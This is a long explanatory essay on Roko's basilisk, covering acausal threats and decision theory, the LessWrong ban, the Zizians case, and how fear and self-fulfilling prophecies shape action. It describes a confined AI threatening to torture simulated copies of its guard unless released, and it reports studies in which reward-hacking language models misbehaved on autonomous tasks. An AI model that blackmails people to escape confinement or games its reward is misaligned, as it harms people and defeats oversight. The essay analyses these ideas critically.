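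Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an AI with humanity's values would behave this way, since torture and blackmail are contrary to those values. He said that if he expected a design to do it, he would build a different one. Later versions of the argument no longer assume the AI is benevolent, only that it has some goal it could have pursued for longer or in more possible worlds if people had helped it. This makes the cruelty easier to believe, but it also makes compliance much less attractive, because the person would be helping to create an AI that tortures people and does not care about human welfare.

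### Newcomb's problem and the theories behind the threat

The fourth premise looks odd, since no punishment can change what people have already done. Roko's idea that punishment might still be worthwhile came from a dispute in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Much of the dispute concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

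Causal decision theory recommends whatever act will cause the best results. Your choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so let p be the probability that the million is there:

Opaque box only: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

For any given p, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, but p differs between people who take one box and people who take both. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, those who take one box receive $900,000 on average and those who take both receive $101,000. Taking one box pays better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Defenders of causal theory answer that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes, 21 per cent favoured taking one, and the rest gave some other answer.

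The prisoner's dilemma raises a similar difficulty. In LessWrong's example, two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy of you who will do whatever you do, the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and defecting looks like a mistake.

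Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory avoids this mistake. Under this theory, you choose as if you were settling the result of a calculation everywhere it takes place, whether in your own head, your copy's head or a predictor's model of you. You therefore cooperate with your copy and take only the opaque box. Under updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed, you follow the policy you would have chosen before you learned what situation you were in. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. Paying now brings you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

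Both theories are unfinished. *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of research problems in AI safety, says Yudkowsky's theory appears superior to its rivals but lists working out its bugs as an open question. *Roko's basilisk*, an article from RationalWiki, a website hostile to LessWrong, notes that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on the theory does not give a complete version. The fourth premise therefore assumes that a future AI will adopt a theory of this sort that nobody has yet fully stated.

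### A threatener who does not exist yet

Roko noticed that theories which allow distant agents to cooperate also seem to allow them to threaten one another. An acausal threat works through the victim's prediction of what the threatener will do, with no causal contact between them. LessWrong's account gives the example of Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, a program that will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that he will exist, so she has a reason to leave the money even though Bob has not yet done anything.

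If Bob follows causal decision theory, the threat fails. By the time he runs, Alice will already have made her decision, so punishing her would only leave him worse off, and she can see this in his code. But if Bob follows timeless or updateless decision theory, he can treat Alice's prediction as an earlier run of the calculation he is now running. By deciding to punish her if she didn't pay, he determines what she predicted, and therefore whether she paid.

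Alice knows exactly how Bob will decide, is sure he will exist, and knows what he wants from her. A person who has read about the basilisk knows none of these things about any future AI. The example shows at most that one possible agent could threaten another in this way.

### What the AI would gain

Let k be the AI's loss from punishing one person who refuses, and g its gain from one person who complies. The table shows the AI's result for each person under three policies.

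| What people do | The AI punishes refusers | The AI never punishes, and people know it | The AI never punishes, but people expect it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never comply | −k | 0 | 0 |
| Comply if they expect punishment | g | 0 | g |

If people never comply, a policy of punishing them loses the AI k, while leaving them alone loses nothing, so the AI has no motive to make the threat. If they comply when threatened, the AI gains g from the policy without having to punish anyone. The threat can therefore benefit the AI only if some people would give in to it. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion in a comment on the original post, where he recommended accepting every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail.

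In practice some people might give in and others refuse. If a fraction x would comply and the AI has to treat everyone alike, punishing refusers pays when:

xg > (1 − x)k, or x > k ÷ (g + k)

If an AI gains 99 times as much from one person complying as it loses by punishing one person who refuses, it benefits from the policy as soon as more than one person in a hundred complies. In that case, refusing would not protect the person who refuses. However, an AI that could predict individuals would do better to spare those certain to refuse, since punishing them would bring only a loss. An AI that could not predict individuals might still punish everyone who refused, but only if its decision to punish affected what people expected.

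For most people, g would also be very small. The novelist Charles Stross points out that if the AI develops from a simpler program that repeatedly improves itself, people alive today will have contributed only very indirectly to its creation. He compares punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

### Whether people could recognise a real threat

Once the AI exists, punishing people for their past actions uses resources without changing what they did. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, and it is decisive for anyone who accepts causal decision theory. He also acknowledged that it cannot settle the matter for people who reject that theory, because the same reasoning would make exact copies of an agent defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

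The waste might also be small. Suppose the punishment is 1,000 times as bad for a person as complying would be. The AI could punish only one refuser in 500, chosen at random. Refusing would still be twice as bad as complying in expectation, and the AI would waste 99.8 per cent less than if it punished every refuser. Some LessWrong users who take the basilisk seriously have made a similar point.

Yudkowsky's more important objection, which he wrote in 2014, is that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. Timeless theory allows two agents to cooperate only if they know a great deal about each other, and even two agents who both want to cooperate may find this hard. RationalWiki's article compares a person trying to model a superintelligence to an ant trying to model a person.

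An AI could take advantage of this ignorance. It would do best if people believed the threat and it never punished anyone, as the last column of the table shows. It would still gain g from each person who complied, and it would avoid losing k for each person who refused. It has a reason to punish people only if they can tell a real threat from an empty one.

Let a be the chance that a person complies if the AI really will punish refusers, and b the chance that the person complies if it will not. Let g be the AI's benefit if the person complies, and k its loss from punishing a refuser. Punishing refusers then gives the AI an expected benefit of g(a − b) and an expected loss of k(1 − a). If people cannot tell whether the AI will punish refusers, a equals b and the benefit is zero.

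A defender of the basilisk can reply that people do not need to know very much, just as Newcomb's predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. The formula partly supports this reply. If a is 11 per cent and b is 10 per cent, punishing is worthwhile when g is more than 89 times k, which is possible for an AI that can punish people using very few resources.

But a and b have to differ, and it is hard to see why they would. People learn about the basilisk from Roko's post and later retellings, and those texts will be the same whatever a future AI decides. A person's idea of the basilisk could depend on the AI's decision only if the person worked out that decision by reasoning much as the AI does. People who attempt this reach opposite answers, so many of them must be reasoning differently from the AI.

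### Who commits first

A resolution to ignore threats seems to work because the AI has to take it as given. But the AI might also try to make people take its own policy as given. Let H be what a person loses by being punished, and c what they lose by complying. If the AI is certain to punish refusers, a person loses c by complying and H by refusing, so they should comply as long as H is larger. If the person is certain to refuse, the AI loses k by punishing and nothing by not punishing, so it should leave the person alone. Each side therefore wants to commit first. The same is true of two drivers heading straight for each other, where one can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

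People have an advantage over a future AI because they exist first. A LessWrong discussion, *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, includes the argument that an AI does not control its own source code before anyone has written it, and so cannot carry out a policy from then. A defender of the threat can answer that an updateless agent does not need to have existed earlier, because once it is running, it works out which policy would have been best all along and follows it.

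But people can do this as well. On updateless reasoning, someone who has already read about the basilisk can still follow the policy that would have been best beforehand, which is to refuse. Updateless theory gives no reason why the AI's policy should come first and the person's second. The AI's designers can also commit in advance, by building an AI that does not blackmail anyone. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a friendly superintelligence could also cancel out the effects of anything people had done because of blackmail, so that no other AI would gain from it.

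A person who resolves to refuse the threat may still give in out of fear, and an AI that predicted them accurately would predict this. RationalWiki's article replies that no decision theory is binding on people. Someone who finds that a theory leads to a terrible result can stop following it without first proving it wrong.

### Trade and shared norms

People can refuse acausal threats without rejecting acausal reasoning. Caspar Oesterheld has explored how such reasoning could support cooperation. If the universe is large enough to contain many other civilisations, some of their inhabitants will reason much as we do. Taking their values into account makes it more likely that they do the same for us, even though neither side can ever contact the other. Oesterheld concludes that every participant should pursue the same impartially weighted sum of all participants' values.

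An exchange like this leaves both sides better off than if neither had thought about the other, while a threat leaves the victim worse off. A person who accepts exchanges and refuses threats therefore gives up very little. But the two can be hard to tell apart. An AI's plan to save only those who had helped it is a threat if it would otherwise have saved everybody, and an offer if not. Yudkowsky himself said that nobody had yet proved formally that ignoring blackmail is the right policy.

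The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks people have paid too much attention to bargains with one distant agent, especially a hostile one. He proposes an alternative, "acausal normalcy", in which a civilisation asks which norms a wide range of civilisations would accept and follows them, since many others would then treat it well. It could work out these norms by argument, much as moral philosophers do, without simulating any of the others. Critch's main examples concern respect for boundaries, such as a rule that aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth. Extortion would violate such norms. Critch, who has proved theorems about when acausal trade is feasible, believes that none of the supposed great dangers of thinking about it survives careful reasoning.

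Nobody can check what distant civilisations would agree to. The norms might also protect only those strong enough to matter to the others. People make agreements with one another but not with the microbes they wash off their hands, and a superintelligence might regard people in the same way. Critch does not expect AI systems to discover and obey the norms automatically. His proposal is still a problem for believers in the basilisk, because if people can reason about distant minds well enough to be blackmailed by them, they should also be able to recognise norms against blackmail, and so should the AI.

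### The opposite threat

If the punishment is terrible enough, even a slight chance that these objections fail might seem a good reason to comply. This is the reasoning of Pascal's mugging, and it leaves out the chance that some other AI will punish people for complying. Let q be the chance of punishment for refusing and r the chance of punishment for complying. The expected values are:

Refuse: −qH

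Comply: −c − rH

Complying is better only if (q − r)H is greater than c.

Suppose H is 1,000 times c. Complying is then worthwhile only if q exceeds r by more than 0.1 percentage points. A few months after his post, Roko wrote of a probability of about 1 in 500, or 0.2 per cent. If q were 0.2 per cent and r were zero, a person should comply. If r were 0.15 per cent, complying would not be worthwhile, and if r were 0.3 per cent, a person should refuse even if c were zero. Imagining a worse punishment does not by itself justify complying, because H multiplies both risks. When H is enormous, c hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether q is greater than r.

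One can easily imagine an AI that punishes its helpers. In Roth's short story *Roko's Wager* (2022), the AI takes revenge on its creators for bringing it into a world of boredom and pain. A more calculating AI with goals opposed to the basilisk's might punish people who had helped the basilisk. Another might punish people who gave in to blackmail, so that blackmailers would gain nothing from it. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky observed that it was just as reasonable to suppose an opposing AI as to suppose Roko's.

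Pascal's wager faces the same problem with rival gods, which philosophers have debated for much longer. Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers consider the many-gods objection a formal problem for the wager, not a substantive one. Even if the infinite expected values tie, a person can still think one god is more likely to exist than another, and choose on that basis. A defender of the basilisk can likewise say that listing opposite threats does not show that q and r are equal.

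That is correct, but the defender still needs a reason to think that q is larger. One suggestion is that Roko's version is the best known, so people and AI systems would most naturally converge on it. Another is that it is the simplest. Saka, in *Pascal's wager and the many gods objection*, rejects similar attempts to favour Pascal's God. Jeff Jordan's admits only traditional religious hypotheses, and George Schlesinger's prefers the simplest hypothesis. The suggestions are no more convincing about AI. What a future AI wants will depend mainly on how people design and train it, and very little on which thought experiment was popular on the internet. Fame might even raise r, since the more people gave in to the basilisk, the more its rivals would gain by deterring them.

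Craig Duncan thinks that the ambitious version of the many-gods objection fails, but that a more modest version is enough to defeat Pascal's wager, because the uncertainty the wager relies on extends further than its defenders allow. A modest version is also enough against the basilisk, because nothing we know makes q greater than r, let alone greater by more than c ÷ H. Nobody has to prove that the opposite threats cancel out exactly. Roko said in 2020 that his argument has the same flaw as Pascal's.

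Rules for choosing without probabilities do not support complying with the threat either. The worst outcome of refusing is H, and the worst outcome of complying is H plus the wasted loss c, so maximin favours refusing. Minimising the largest possible regret also favours refusing. A person who refuses and turns out to be wrong could have avoided H by giving up c, which is a regret of H − c. A person who complies and is punished for it could have avoided both losses by refusing, which is a regret of H + c.

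### A version without blackmail

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong user's post, tries to get around the policy of ignoring blackmail. In its scenario, somebody has filled the universe with simulated people who are wondering whether to create more simulations like their own, and those who decide against it suffer a horrible fate. Anyone now wondering about this might be one of the simulated people, in which case no one is bargaining with them and they have no threat to ignore.

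The post uses a calculation to argue that this is more likely than it sounds. Suppose one person in 10,000 considers the question in the world as it appears to be, but nearly everyone does in a universe full of these simulations. If you find yourself considering it, the odds that you live in such a universe would then rise by a factor of 10,000, for example from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

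This multiplication assumes that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers who exist. In the discussion that followed, the author conceded that this might be a mistake, because exactly one observer is you in either kind of universe. The calculation applies equally to a universe full of simulated people who suffer if they decide in favour. Considering the question multiplies the odds of both universes by 10,000, so it gives no reason to think that q is greater than r.

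RationalWiki's article points out that the AI also could not rule out being in a simulation itself, run by a more powerful AI to test whether it would torture people. A commenter on the post adds that an agent who believed in such threats would be busy placating whoever might be simulating it, and would have little reason to bother with people who died long ago.

### What a believer would have to establish

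Some people who know these objections well still think the matter is unsettled, because the objection from waste depends on causal decision theory, nobody knows how much knowledge an acausal threat requires, and ignorance about rival AI systems does not prove that their threats cancel out. Yudkowsky said that he knew of further obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way round them. No one has proved acausal extortion impossible, but a person does not need such a proof to refuse, because the threat gives them a reason to comply only if a long series of claims is true.

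Those claims include all six of Roko's premises, or replacements for the first two if the AI is not benevolent. The fifth is especially hard to establish when the person has died, because the AI would have to reconstruct them from information that has mostly disappeared, and they would need a reason to treat the copy's suffering as their own. The believer also has to show that refusing would not remove the AI's motive, and that punishment for refusing is sufficiently more likely than punishment for complying.

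A threat from an AI that already exists would be easier to assess. In one version of a scenario that LessWrong users discuss, an AI confined to a computer threatens to create billions of copies of its guard and torture them unless he lets it out. It adds that he may be one of the copies. The guard knows that the AI exists, that it wants to get out and that it can observe his decision. He would still have good reasons to refuse, but he could investigate the threat by asking how much computing power the AI has and whether anyone could use it to make a copy of him.

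The theory behind the basilisk can also be investigated. One LessWrong user has suggested writing a program that reasons its way into giving in to acausal blackmail, so that others can look for the mistake. If they found none, they would have learned that an agent like Bob can threaten an agent like Alice, but not which AI people will build, or whether it would punish those who refused to help it or those who agreed.

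## Ask whether an idea's effects can stand in for its truth

Roko's basilisk gives nobody a good reason to obey a future AI, but fear of it has reportedly given someone nightmares. An idea's motivating effect is what believing or fearing it leads people to do, and a false idea can have a large motivating effect. People often confuse three conclusions they draw from this, although each would justify something different.

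| Claim | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| An idea can move people even if it is false | Care in how people spread it |
| If an idea moves people in a useful direction, they may believe or promote it without proof | Believing in a danger, or campaigning about it, without evidence that it is real |
| Believing an idea can help make it true or false | Allowing for people's reactions when making or judging a forecast |

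An idea's effects could replace evidence only if the claim about usefulness is true. The claim about care is more modest, and the history of the basilisk is a good test of it.

### The ban and the publicity

There is little evidence for the nightmares. Roko reported second-hand that the idea had severely worried one person at Yudkowsky's research institute, who wished to remain anonymous. Roko later said he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

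In an angry reply that LessWrong quotes, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for removing the post. He did not want it to give people nightmares, and he did not want anyone to think about AIs that might blackmail people in enough detail to give those AIs a motive to do it. The worry about nightmares applies whether or not the idea is true, since someone only has to find it convincing. But the worry about motives depended on some version of the argument being right, because thinking about a distant AI could give it a motive only if acausal threats can work.

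He later explained more fully on Reddit that he had been shocked to see someone come up with an idea, believe it would get its readers tortured, and promptly publish it. He said ideas of this type could not benefit anyone, so their plausibility did not matter. He compared spreading them to the vandalism in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which people paint a mind-destroying image on walls.

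Suppose reading an idea brings a benefit b and has a probability p of causing a harm h. Spreading it is worthwhile only if b is greater than p × h. If b is zero, any chance of harm is reason enough not to spread the idea, which is why Yudkowsky saw no need to estimate p. This reasoning is sound if the benefit is zero and silence does no harm. But readers of the original thread could also see other users' objections, and a good objection helps someone who is already frightened considerably. The post was also public by the time he deleted it, so he could no longer keep the idea secret. He could only leave it next to its objections or remove both.

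Removing both made the idea famous. A few months later, an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki that LessWrong was censoring an idea too horrible to know about, and that its users really believed in it. Because nobody could discuss it on LessWrong, RationalWiki remained the main source for several years. Its editors misread Roko's argument as support for Yudkowsky's project. In 2014 the magazine Slate called the basilisk "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time". The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video, and in 2018 the same pun brought her together with Elon Musk. Meanwhile, Gwern, a LessWrong user, reported that only a few people there seemed to take the idea very seriously.

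A ban can therefore do more harm than the post it removes. Suppose 1,000 people would have read the original thread and one in 100, or ten people, would have been distressed. If publicity from the ban brings the idea to a million people, it will also distress ten even if only one in 100,000 is susceptible. But LessWrong warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident, and nobody knows how many people would have heard of the basilisk without the ban.

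An information hazard is information that can cause harm when people know or spread it. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen are hazardous because they are correct, and no rebuttal can make them safer. The basilisk frightens people only if they think it might be true, so showing them why it fails removes much of the harm. Handling an idea like this carefully usually means explaining the objections along with it and not pressing it on someone who is already anxious. It doesn't mean treating the idea as forbidden knowledge. Bostrom's advice about information hazards, as quoted on LessWrong, is that "in many cases, the best response is no response".

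A frightening idea can also damage the reputation of better ones. Peter Hurford argues that promoting several strange ideas at once makes people less likely to take any of them seriously. Critics have often cited the basilisk as evidence that LessWrong's users hold absurd beliefs. Readers who accept this may also dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, which is much better supported. Ozy Frantz replies that strangeness can attract people who are open to unusual ideas, and both may be right about different audiences.

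### What is known about Ziz LaSota

The most serious harm that people have connected with the basilisk involves Ziz LaSota, a former member of the LessWrong community. In 2025 the New York Times reported that she was preoccupied with the idea and quoted her blog, where she wrote that she feared hostile AIs would band together and torture her for as long as the universe lasted if she kept trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat, in which an AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world.

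Authorities describe LaSota as the leader of a small group, known to outsiders as the Zizians, whose members they have linked to six deaths since 2022. Her lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, according to WTOP News' *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026). Two of the dead were associates of the group. A California landlord shot one of them during what prosecutors say was an attack on him, and the other died in a gunfight with border agents in Vermont.

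Most claims about these deaths are still allegations. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged Michelle Zajko in June 2026 with murdering her parents, which she denies (WTOP News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026). Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering a border agent in Vermont and could face the death penalty. Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) describes a September hearing in that case, the first in more than a year, at which the judge was still trying to settle disputes over sharing evidence. In California, a trial over the attack on the landlord is due to start in January 2027. He was later stabbed to death, in January 2025, and prosecutors allege that the killer wanted to stop him from testifying.

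Moise (2026) notes in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge in Maryland of possessing guns while a fugitive, and she also faces a charge in Pennsylvania of obstructing the investigation into the deaths of Zajko's parents. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported on 12 November that she would defend herself, after a dispute about whether she was mentally competent to stand trial. Ngo, in *Judge denies trans death cult leader's release*, an account openly hostile to her, says that the judge refused on 24 November to release her before the trial.

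LaSota's blog is good evidence that a threat from future AIs frightened at least one person for some time, but not that the basilisk caused anyone's death. The group's reported beliefs also concern veganism, animal rights and gender identity, and the motive prosecutors allege for the landlord's killing has nothing to do with AI. Many other people have read about the basilisk without harming anyone.

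The group's reported interest in decision theory may be more relevant than the basilisk itself. Members reportedly believed that timeless decision theory required absolute resistance to anything they regarded as blackmail. Refusing to give in is a good policy towards an imaginary AI, which loses nothing by leaving a person alone, but it could be disastrous for someone who sees ordinary disputes with other people as blackmail. This is another reason to explain the limits of such ideas when presenting them.

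### The basilisk as implicit religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler suggested in 2018 that the basilisk is an example of implicit religion, a term for commitments that take a religious form even among people who do not consider themselves religious. Like the god of some religions, Roko's AI knows what people did during their lives, judges them after their deaths and punishes those who did not serve it. Hearing about the AI also creates a duty to it, much as some Christians have thought that people become answerable for rejecting the gospel only once they have heard it.

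Singler's reading helps explain why the idea can grip people who would never be moved by a sermon about hell. It does not show that the idea is false, since people can describe a real danger in religious terms. But if the basilisk's familiar form would make it gripping whether or not the AI was real, its grip on people is no evidence that the AI is real. The reading also fits a few frightened individuals much better than it fits LessWrong as a whole, where most users rejected Roko's argument.

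Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation with roots in the same community, told the New York Times that the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody is already "a chunk of the way" towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Her warning about how believers may treat one another is reasonable, but we can't use the psychology of people who worry about AI to determine whether it could kill everybody.

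### Whether a useful belief needs evidence

Someone might say that a dated story of doom, or even the basilisk, is worth believing because it drives people into AI safety work. The best-known defence of believing without proof is the philosopher William James's essay "The Will to Believe" (1896). James thought that people may let their hopes and fears decide a question if the evidence cannot settle it, the choice is momentous and they cannot avoid choosing. In one of his examples, a person who assumes that a new acquaintance likes them behaves more warmly, which makes the acquaintance more likely to like them.

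James was replying to the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had imagined a shipowner whose old ship may need expensive repairs. The owner persuades himself that it is sound, sends it to sea full of emigrants and collects the insurance when it sinks. His belief is very useful to him. Clifford held that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right, on the evidence he had, to believe it was sound.

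The friendship example works because the belief helps make itself true. A belief about what a future AI will want is more like the shipowner's, since the believer's confidence doesn't help make it true. As with Pascal's wager, the rewards of the belief are not evidence for it. An observation supports an idea only if the observation is more likely when the idea is true than when it is false. Suppose someone puts the chance that the basilisk's threat is real at one in a million, and thinks the story would frighten people equally either way. When they learn that it does frighten people, they should still put the chance at one in a million.

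The claim that a belief is useful also needs evidence. Frightening people into AI safety research is useful only if AI is dangerous and the research makes it less so, and their fear is not evidence of either. Advocates need good evidence for both to know that the belief is useful, and if they have it, they can cite it instead of the basilisk. The pragmatic argument therefore still depends on how dangerous AI is, though people may have stopped asking by the time the question comes up.

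People also cannot believe things at will. If someone offered you $1 million to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have a good reason to want the belief, but you could not form it just by deciding to. Pascal knew this, and advised people who wanted to believe in God to act as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until they came to believe. Someone could likewise surround themselves with frightening stories about AI and people who accept them. But this would work by making them worse at noticing objections, and the damage might spread to their other beliefs. They can get most of the practical benefit without the belief, because people can prepare for an event they do not expect, as pilots do when they practise for engine failure.

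The idea may also motivate people to do the wrong thing. In the best-known version of the basilisk, the AI spares people who hasten its arrival. If the real danger is that people will lose control of advanced AI, haste leaves less time to prevent it, so a person worried about loss of control should not want anyone to believe in the basilisk. Roko's original version at least demanded donations towards reducing existential risk, while LaSota's version threatened people who tried to save the world. Small changes in the story can push people to speed up AI, to make it safer or to give up. Suppose a frightening story moves 100 people to act, of whom 30 reduce the danger by one unit each and 70 increase it by one unit each. The story has motivated many people, but it has increased the danger by 40 units.

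### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The belief in James's friendship example is one of many that affect whether they come true. The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction that makes itself come true a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to fail and rush to withdraw their money. A self-defeating prophecy instead prevents what it predicts. For example, a radio report that a road will be jammed may send enough drivers elsewhere to keep it clear.

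The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, wants warnings of catastrophe to be self-defeating in this way. He begins with a parable by Günther Anders. Noah, tired of announcing a flood that nobody believes in, puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a person mourning a close relative may wear. A crowd asks who has died. Noah says that many have, and that the dead are the people asking. They ask when this happened, and he answers, "Tomorrow." He is mourning them today because the day after tomorrow nobody will be left to do it. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

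Dupuy thinks the usual obstacle to preventing a catastrophe is that people do not believe what they already know. He writes that many European Jews refused to believe in industrial extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz, and that the world had known about global warming for more than twenty-five years without doing enough about it. Because more research would not have helped in such cases, Dupuy criticises the precautionary principle for assuming that people fail to act because they are uncertain. He proposes that people imagine looking back on the catastrophe after it has happened. They should see it both as fated and as an accident that might not have occurred, as an audience does when Oedipus kills his father.

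This leads to a paradox. If the doomsayer makes the catastrophe seem certain and people respond by preventing it, the prophecy turns out to be false. A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and publishing a forecast of p leads to precautions that reduce the chance by half of p. The chance after publication is:

0.5 − 0.5p

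Suppose that announcing a probability p for an event changes its actual probability to 0.5 − 0.5p. A forecaster who announces 50 per cent then lowers the chance to 25 per cent, which makes the forecast wrong. The only forecast that stays accurate once people hear it is about 33 per cent, where p = 0.5 − 0.5p. Dupuy similarly wants a prediction that agrees with the event it influences. But he also wants people to picture the catastrophe as part of a fixed future, and if the catastrophe is certain, precautions can't prevent it.

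An ordinary warning avoids the paradox because it describes only what will happen if nobody acts, which can be true even if people act and the disaster doesn't happen. Dupuy accepts that prevention normally works this way, but objects that a conditional warning is too easy to ignore. His parable cannot settle the psychological question of whether a prophecy of certain doom would work better. Such a prophecy could also persuade people that building an ark is pointless.

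A warning that prevents a disaster also looks foolish afterwards. Dupuy quotes Jonas, who thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists because things had turned out well, since "to have been wrong may have been their merit". That is sometimes true, but anyone whose prediction of disaster failed can say it. Observers can judge this defence by asking what people did in response, because a warning that everyone ignored cannot have averted the disaster. Suppose they think there was an even chance that the danger was real, and that if it was, the precautions taken had a 90 per cent chance of averting it. When no catastrophe follows, the chance that the danger was real falls only to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47 per cent. If nobody did much, and a real danger would have had only a 10 per cent chance of passing harmlessly, it falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent.

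Dupuy's approach suits dangers that people know about but do not take in. Informed people disagree, however, about whether speculative AI risks are real. An expert who doubts that superintelligence will turn on humanity may be failing to face an unwelcome truth, but may also have good reasons for doubt, which a vivid act of mourning does not address.

### Stories that come true

A fiction can also become real because people captivated by it act in ways that make it true, whereas Noah's listeners build an ark to make his story false. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group formed around Sadie Plant and Nick Land at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, used the word "hyperstition" for such fictions.

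Sometimes either of two conflicting beliefs would come true if everyone held it. If all of a bank's customers expect it to survive, it will, and if they all expect it to fail, it may fail. The bank's accounts alone cannot show which will happen, so anyone judging its prospects has to consider what the customers believe. But beliefs can affect only events that depend on what the believers do. Investors who expect superintelligence can pay for computers and researchers, but their confidence cannot remove a scientific barrier.

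The basilisk is partly self-fulfilling, because an AI could gain more by making such a threat if more people would give in to it. But frightened people might build an AI that would not punish anyone. *AI 2027* could also affect its own accuracy, since a story about companies racing to automate research might encourage real companies to race or alarm governments into slowing them down. The story alone doesn't show which effect would be larger.

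Stories about AI can come true more directly, because developers train language models on what people write, including stories about machines that turn against their makers. If a model learns from this text that AI systems deceive people, it may be more likely to deceive people itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled study of it. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output) and varied how much of the text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Training the models further to act as assistants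 weakened these effects but did not remove them.

This is much better evidence than speculation about what models might pick up from science fiction, because the researchers changed the text and measured the result. However, they used models that were small compared with leading commercial ones, and deliberately raised the share of one kind of document. The study shows that writing about AI can influence how a model behaves, but not how much any one novel or essay contributes.

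*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to reward hack, or get a high score by cheating at their task, also began to misbehave in other ways. Standard safety training made them behave well in conversation, but they still misbehaved when they carried out tasks on their own. The misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad. The harm therefore seems to have depended on both the cheating and what the models had learned to associate with it. Evan Hubinger has suggested that the problem could become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because people write especially negatively about such machines.

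Developers can act on these results without asking anyone to stop warning about AI. They choose the training text, so they can leave some documents out or, as Tice and colleagues did, add examples of good behaviour. Public silence would be a much worse remedy, since people need to discuss a danger to reduce it. The results also do not make the warnings mistaken, because a model that became dangerous by learning from stories would still be dangerous.

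### Which of the claims survives

A false idea can affect people, which justifies care with Roko's basilisk even though its threat gives nobody a reason to obey. It does not justify Yudkowsky's ban, which kept the objections from frightened readers and brought the idea many new readers. Belief can also change the facts, as it does in bank runs, public warnings and, on early evidence, the training of language models. Anyone who relies on this claim still has to show how the belief would produce the effect, and in which direction.

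The usefulness of believing in a danger does not justify believing in it or promoting it. No one can call the belief useful without evidence that the danger is real, and anyone who has that evidence can base the belief on it instead. They may still choose to frighten people with the evidence, but they cannot assume that frightened people will do what they hope.

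## Find out whether fear moves people to act

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's attitudes or behavior by describing a danger to them or to something they care about. Health campaigners have long used fear appeals against smoking and drinking, and psychologists have tested them since the 1950s. The few tests of frightening messages about AI are recent. Most measure what people believe or say they would do, because what they later do is much harder to find out.

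### When fear leads to action

A message can frighten people without changing what they do. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against messages that make them anxious. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, some stop paying attention, some turn against the person delivering the message, and others forget what they heard or persuade themselves that the danger is small.

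Kim Witte's extended parallel process model is one of the most widely used accounts of when fear moves people to act. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains that Witte combined earlier theories and made fear central again. On her model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If the threat seems slight, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to take it. Those who think they can protect themselves try to control the danger by taking the action, while the rest try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

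A warning about tetanus can include the address of a clinic that offers the vaccine, but a warning about superintelligence can't offer such an effective step, because the main things an ordinary person can do are political, and one letter to a politician is unlikely to change a law. If Witte is right, an advocate who only describes how terrible extinction would be may lead people to put it out of their minds. The advocate would do better to also recommend a particular measure, and explain why it would work and how the audience can help bring it about.

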